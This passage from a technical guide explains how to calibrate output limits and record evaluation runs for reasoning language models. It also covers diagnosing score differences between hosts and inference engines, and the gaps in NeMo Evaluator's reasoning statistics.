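$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of changing and a 10,000-token response has about a 63% chance. The value of $q$ varies with the model and the engine, but responses from reasoning models will generally be more likely to change than those from models that answer at once.

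*Inference for Reasoning Models* found such changes within a single engine. Switching only the attention backend, the code that relates each token to earlier ones, changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Different text often leads to the same answer, so the effect on scores can be much smaller.

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain a spread of 16.6 points. If five engines each had an expected accuracy of 80% on all 1,319 GSM8K questions and their results were independent, their scores would typically span about 2.6 points. The larger spread suggests that something consistently lowers some engines' scores. Default settings are an obvious candidate, although some optimisations may also make a model slightly worse on average.

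Readers often can't check which inference engine a paper used. Pape and others identified 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

### Finding the cause of a gap between hosts

Companies that host open-weight models add further differences, because each host chooses the engine, its settings and the reasoning parser, and sometimes uses a compressed, lower-precision copy of the weights. Customers see only the responses, but these are enough to distinguish the most common causes of these differences.

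In this invented example, four hosts serve the same model, and each answers the same 500 questions.

| | Host A | Host B | Host C | Host D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off responses | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Finished, but answer field empty | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Finished with an answer | 490 | 440 | 440 | 490 |
| Correct | 441 | 396 | 396 | 396 |
| Score | 88.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Hosts B, C and D have the same score for different reasons. Host B cut off six times as many responses as host A, so the evaluator should look for a lower output limit or a different default reasoning effort. If raising the limit brings the score to about 88%, the model was working normally.

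Host C's responses finished, but a tenth of them have an empty answer field. The parser has probably put the answer in the reasoning field. The evaluator can check this by reading a few of these responses, and may be able to rescore the saved text without running the model again.

Host D has neither problem, so its answers are wrong more often. The next step is to compare results question by question. Numerical drift should change about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If host A alone were right on 40 questions and host D alone on 38, drift would be a reasonable explanation. But host A got 45 more questions right in total, which could mean, for example, 60 that only host A got right and 15 that only host D did. A split that uneven points to a consistent cause, such as lower-precision weights or a different prompt template.

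Running the questions twice on the same host, with the same setup, shows how many answers change from run to run. If 70 answers change between those runs, 78 changes between two different hosts are unremarkable. If the developer offers its own service, that is also a useful reference, because the developer has the strongest reason to run the model correctly.

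## Choosing output limits and recording a run

An evaluator can find a suitable output limit with a short trial. The trial should come before the main run, because changing the limit after seeing the scores may favor a particular model.

### Calibrating the limit

A small team could follow these steps:

1. Send about ten questions to each model. Check that the reasoning arrives in the expected field and that the log contains the answer, the stop reason and the token counts.
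2. Draw about 100 questions at random for each benchmark, and keep them out of the final score.
3. Run every model on them with a generous limit and count the responses that reach it.
4. Double the limit and repeat until the cut-off rate is near zero and the score stops moving. If the rate stops falling first, read the remaining responses to see whether they are loops.
5. Write down the limit, and the rule for scoring missing answers, before the main run. If all the models share one limit, use the limit that the longest-reasoning model needs.
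6. Count the cut-offs again in the main run, separately for each model and benchmark.

OpenAI suggests reserving 25,000 tokens at first. That is a reasonable starting point but not a safe final setting for every test, since Qwen3-8B sometimes reached a limit of 32,768 on AIME. The length needed varies widely between tests, even for one model. *DiffAdapt* (2025), which proposes a way to shorten reasoning, ran Qwen3-4B with a limit of 32K tokens, and the model's longest responses were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024.

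Two comparisons in *Inference for Reasoning Models* show what to look for in step 4. Both used Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, apparently with thinking off. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens produced the 197 improvements in 512 items mentioned earlier. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed only seven of 1,319 answers, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. These results show that 256 tokens was too low and 1,024 was enough.

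The acceptable cut-off rate depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to measure. When cut-off responses count as wrong, a 1% cut-off rate can lower a model's score by at most one percentage point, which matters for a one-point gap between two models but not for a ten-point gap.

One run with a high limit can often replace several runs with lower ones. Because the limit normally doesn't change what the model writes, a response that took 9,000 tokens would not have finished under a limit of 8,000. The evaluator can calculate the cut-off rate at any lower limit from the token counts, even if the provider hides the reasoning. This doesn't work when the software sets the reasoning budget as a share of the limit, as OpenRouter does for older Claude models.

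*GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, used this method for Qwen3.8-27B. It ran the model with a limit of 250,000 tokens and counted every response that reached 128,000 tokens as cut off. At the lower limit, 150 of 500 responses were cut off and the score was 66.8%. At the higher limit, 16 more responses were correct and the score rose to 70.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra had no cut-offs in 500 responses at 128,000 tokens, so calibrating on that model alone would not have revealed the cut-offs in Qwen3.8-27B's responses.

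The output length at which scores level off also differs between models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which used programming olympiad problems, Qwen3-235B-A22B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, while both gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-R1 were still improving at their maximum lengths.

The team should also decide in advance what to do if the trial fails. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* tested a limit of 2,048 tokens on 300 development questions and required 90% of the reasoning to finish. No combination of model and task met that requirement, but the paper kept the limit at 2,048, which led to the uneven cut-off rates described earlier. A better rule would have required raising the limit or dropping the comparison.

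Official guidance from nine countries and the European Union also recommends tuning settings on questions separate from those used for the reported score. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the score, which would leave only 40 to 60 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for the score. The guide adds that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, and choosing one output limit needs far fewer than choosing a prompt. For a very small benchmark such as AIME, a team could choose the limit using problems from another year.

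### What a small sample can show

A sample with no cut-offs does not prove that the main run will have none. If the true cut-off rate is $p$ and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no cut-offs in $n$ responses is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 100 responses,

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%.$$

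Dividing 3 by the number of responses gives nearly the same result for all but very small samples.

| Responses, with no cut-offs | Highest plausible cut-off rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces*, a guide to its harness, recommends a trial with ten questions per benchmark. That is enough to find a wrong setting or a missing field, but it could easily miss a limit that cuts off a fifth of the responses.

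The calculation assumes a random sample of different questions. The first 100 questions may be easier than the rest if the benchmark is sorted by difficulty, and ten attempts at each of ten questions give much less information than one attempt at each of 100 questions.

Setting the limit at the longest response in the trial, as *DiffAdapt* roughly did, is also risky. If the trial has 100 responses, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of being longer than all of them. Over 1,000 questions, about ten responses would be cut off on average. Doubling the longest length gives a useful margin and usually adds very little compute.

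### When a high limit is expensive

Providers charge for the tokens a model generates, not for the limit. When the limit in the GSM8K test rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew by only about 1%, from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens.

When some responses loop, a higher limit can make a run use many more tokens. Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses finish after 1,000 tokens each and the other ten loop until they reach the limit. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the ten loops use about a quarter of all the tokens. With a limit of 131,072, they use more than half, and the evaluator still has ten missing answers.

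The cut-off rate shows whether a higher output limit lets more responses finish. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with limits of 32K and 64K tokens. Most responses that exceeded 32K tokens also exceeded 64K, so doubling the limit hardly reduced the cut-offs. An evaluator who sees this pattern should stop raising the limit and report the remaining cut-offs.

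A timeout can act as a second, hidden limit. At 50 tokens per second, a response of 32,768 tokens takes almost 11 minutes, so a harness with a 10-minute timeout would never receive it. The request would fail without a stop reason, and if the harness retries it, the evaluator might pay for the same long response again. NVIDIA sets the timeout to an hour in its example for reasoning models.

Long responses also slow down a team that runs its own server. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a server with one graphics processor that had enough working memory for about 245,000 tokens while running Qwen3-14B. That is enough for 119 sequences of 2,048 tokens at once, including prompts, but only seven sequences of 32,768 tokens.

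### Asking the model to reason less

*Inference for Reasoning Models* tested whether stating a reasoning budget in the prompt saves tokens. It used two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and repeated each condition with five random seeds.

| Model | Reasoning tokens requested | Average used | Difference | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
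| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Both models went over the smallest budget and stayed well under the largest. According to the book, the length depends on the problem and the stated budget is only advice. The request still had some effect, since quadrupling the budget increased token use by 70% for Qwen3-8B and 42% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

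A stated budget may therefore shorten the reasoning, but it cannot replace an output limit, which needs to be well above the budget. Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems, so a hard limit of 256 tokens would have cut off at least that many. Accuracy hardly changed with the budget, but GSM8K is easy for these models, so a smaller budget might still lower accuracy on a test like AIME.

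### What another team needs to know

Published results rarely include enough detail to repeat a run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature, the output limit or whether reasoning was on.

The table shows a record for host A in the earlier example of four hosts serving the same model. All the entries are invented, and the score and cut-offs come from that example.

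| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model requested and served | example-32b; example-32b, September version |
| Host and dates | Host A, 1–2 December 2026 |
| Questions and prompt | 500 questions, version 1.2; full prompt template attached |
| Effort sent and applied | medium; high, because the host has no medium level |
| Output limit | 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together |
| Calibration | 100 other questions, no cut-offs |
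| Timeout | 3,600 seconds, never reached |
| Stop reasons | stop: 490; max_tokens: 10 |
| Reasoning tokens | median 3,900; 95th percentile 17,200 |
| Answer tokens | median 140; 95th percentile 410 |
| Form of reasoning returned | full text, in its own field |
| Parser and extractor | the host's parser; letter in the requested format, version 2 |
| Retries | 3 after server errors; none after cut-offs |
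| Forced answers | 10, of which 4 correct; flagged and left out of the score |
| Score | 441 of 500 (88.2%), with cut-offs marked wrong |

Readers can use this record to recalculate the score under other rules. Including the forced answers would raise it to 89.0%, and counting every cut-off response as correct would raise it to 90.2%, the highest possible score. The main run's cut-off rate of 2% is consistent with the trial, which had no cut-offs in a sample of 100, because a true rate as high as 3% could plausibly produce that result.

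A run record needs separate entries for the model requested and the model that answered, because a model name can point to a newer version, or a fallback model can answer instead. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a test of decisions based on changing text, logs both names. The reasoning effort applied is harder to establish because the response may not include it. The evaluator can save the request as the harness sent it, after any conversion, and look up how the host handles the effort value it contains.

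For a closed model, the record should show whether the provider returned the reasoning as a summary, as encrypted data or not at all, and which setting produced that result. If the provider reports only one token total for reasoning and answer combined, the record should include that total, with any split between the two labelled as an estimate.

The entry for retries should include the rule for retrying as well as the number of retries. *GEMS-RAG* (2026), a study of question answering over engineering standards, gave Claude a limit of 16,000 tokens and one retry at 32,000 if the answer was cut off. It never retried an answer for being wrong, and it kept the record of each original failure, so the score on first attempts can also be calculated.

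In addition to the summary table, the team should save the same information for every item, including the raw response, so that others can apply a different extractor or scoring rule without running the model again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends creating the record before the run starts and having software reject a run with missing fields. It also recommends exact version identifiers, because a label such as "main" can later refer to different files.

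Teams can use Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results, instead of designing their own. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a tool that converts logs from lm-eval, Inspect and the HELM harness into this format. The format accepts incomplete records, which makes it easier to contribute results but means that a valid file may lack the output limit or the stop reasons.

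### What NeMo Evaluator can fill in

NeMo Evaluator saves statistics about the reasoning after each run. In the NVIDIA sample log mentioned earlier, the reasoning finished in all 2,860 responses that contained any. NVIDIA takes this to mean that the output limit was high enough. That is usually a fair conclusion, but NVIDIA's source code shows that the statistics can miss some cut-offs:

- The code counts reasoning as finished if it finds a closing tag or, when the server has separated the reasoning, if the answer field contains any text. A response that stops in the middle of its answer therefore counts as finished.
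- If the answer field has no value at all, the code skips the response and leaves it out of the total.
- If a cut-off response contains no tags because the opening one was in the prompt, the code counts it as a response without reasoning.

The 812 sample responses without reasoning are unlikely to include cut-offs of this last kind if the run used the 32,768-token limit from NVIDIA's example settings. The longest response in the sample was 863 words, well short of that limit.

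An evaluator should also compare the total number of responses with the number expected. A lower total may mean that the code skipped some. A higher total may mean that the statistics include an earlier run, because the code saves its totals in a temporary folder by default and loads them again when it next starts.

The sample's average of 153 words of reasoning counts the 812 responses without reasoning as zero. The average for the other 2,860 is about 196 words. The sample also lists the total number of reasoning tokens as zero, because the server did not report token counts. The record should list that total as missing.

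NeMo Evaluator's statistics include the number of responses with reasoning, the number with unfinished reasoning, and the average and maximum lengths. They leave out stop reasons, medians and the effort applied, so whoever runs the evaluation has to save the original requests and responses to complete the record.
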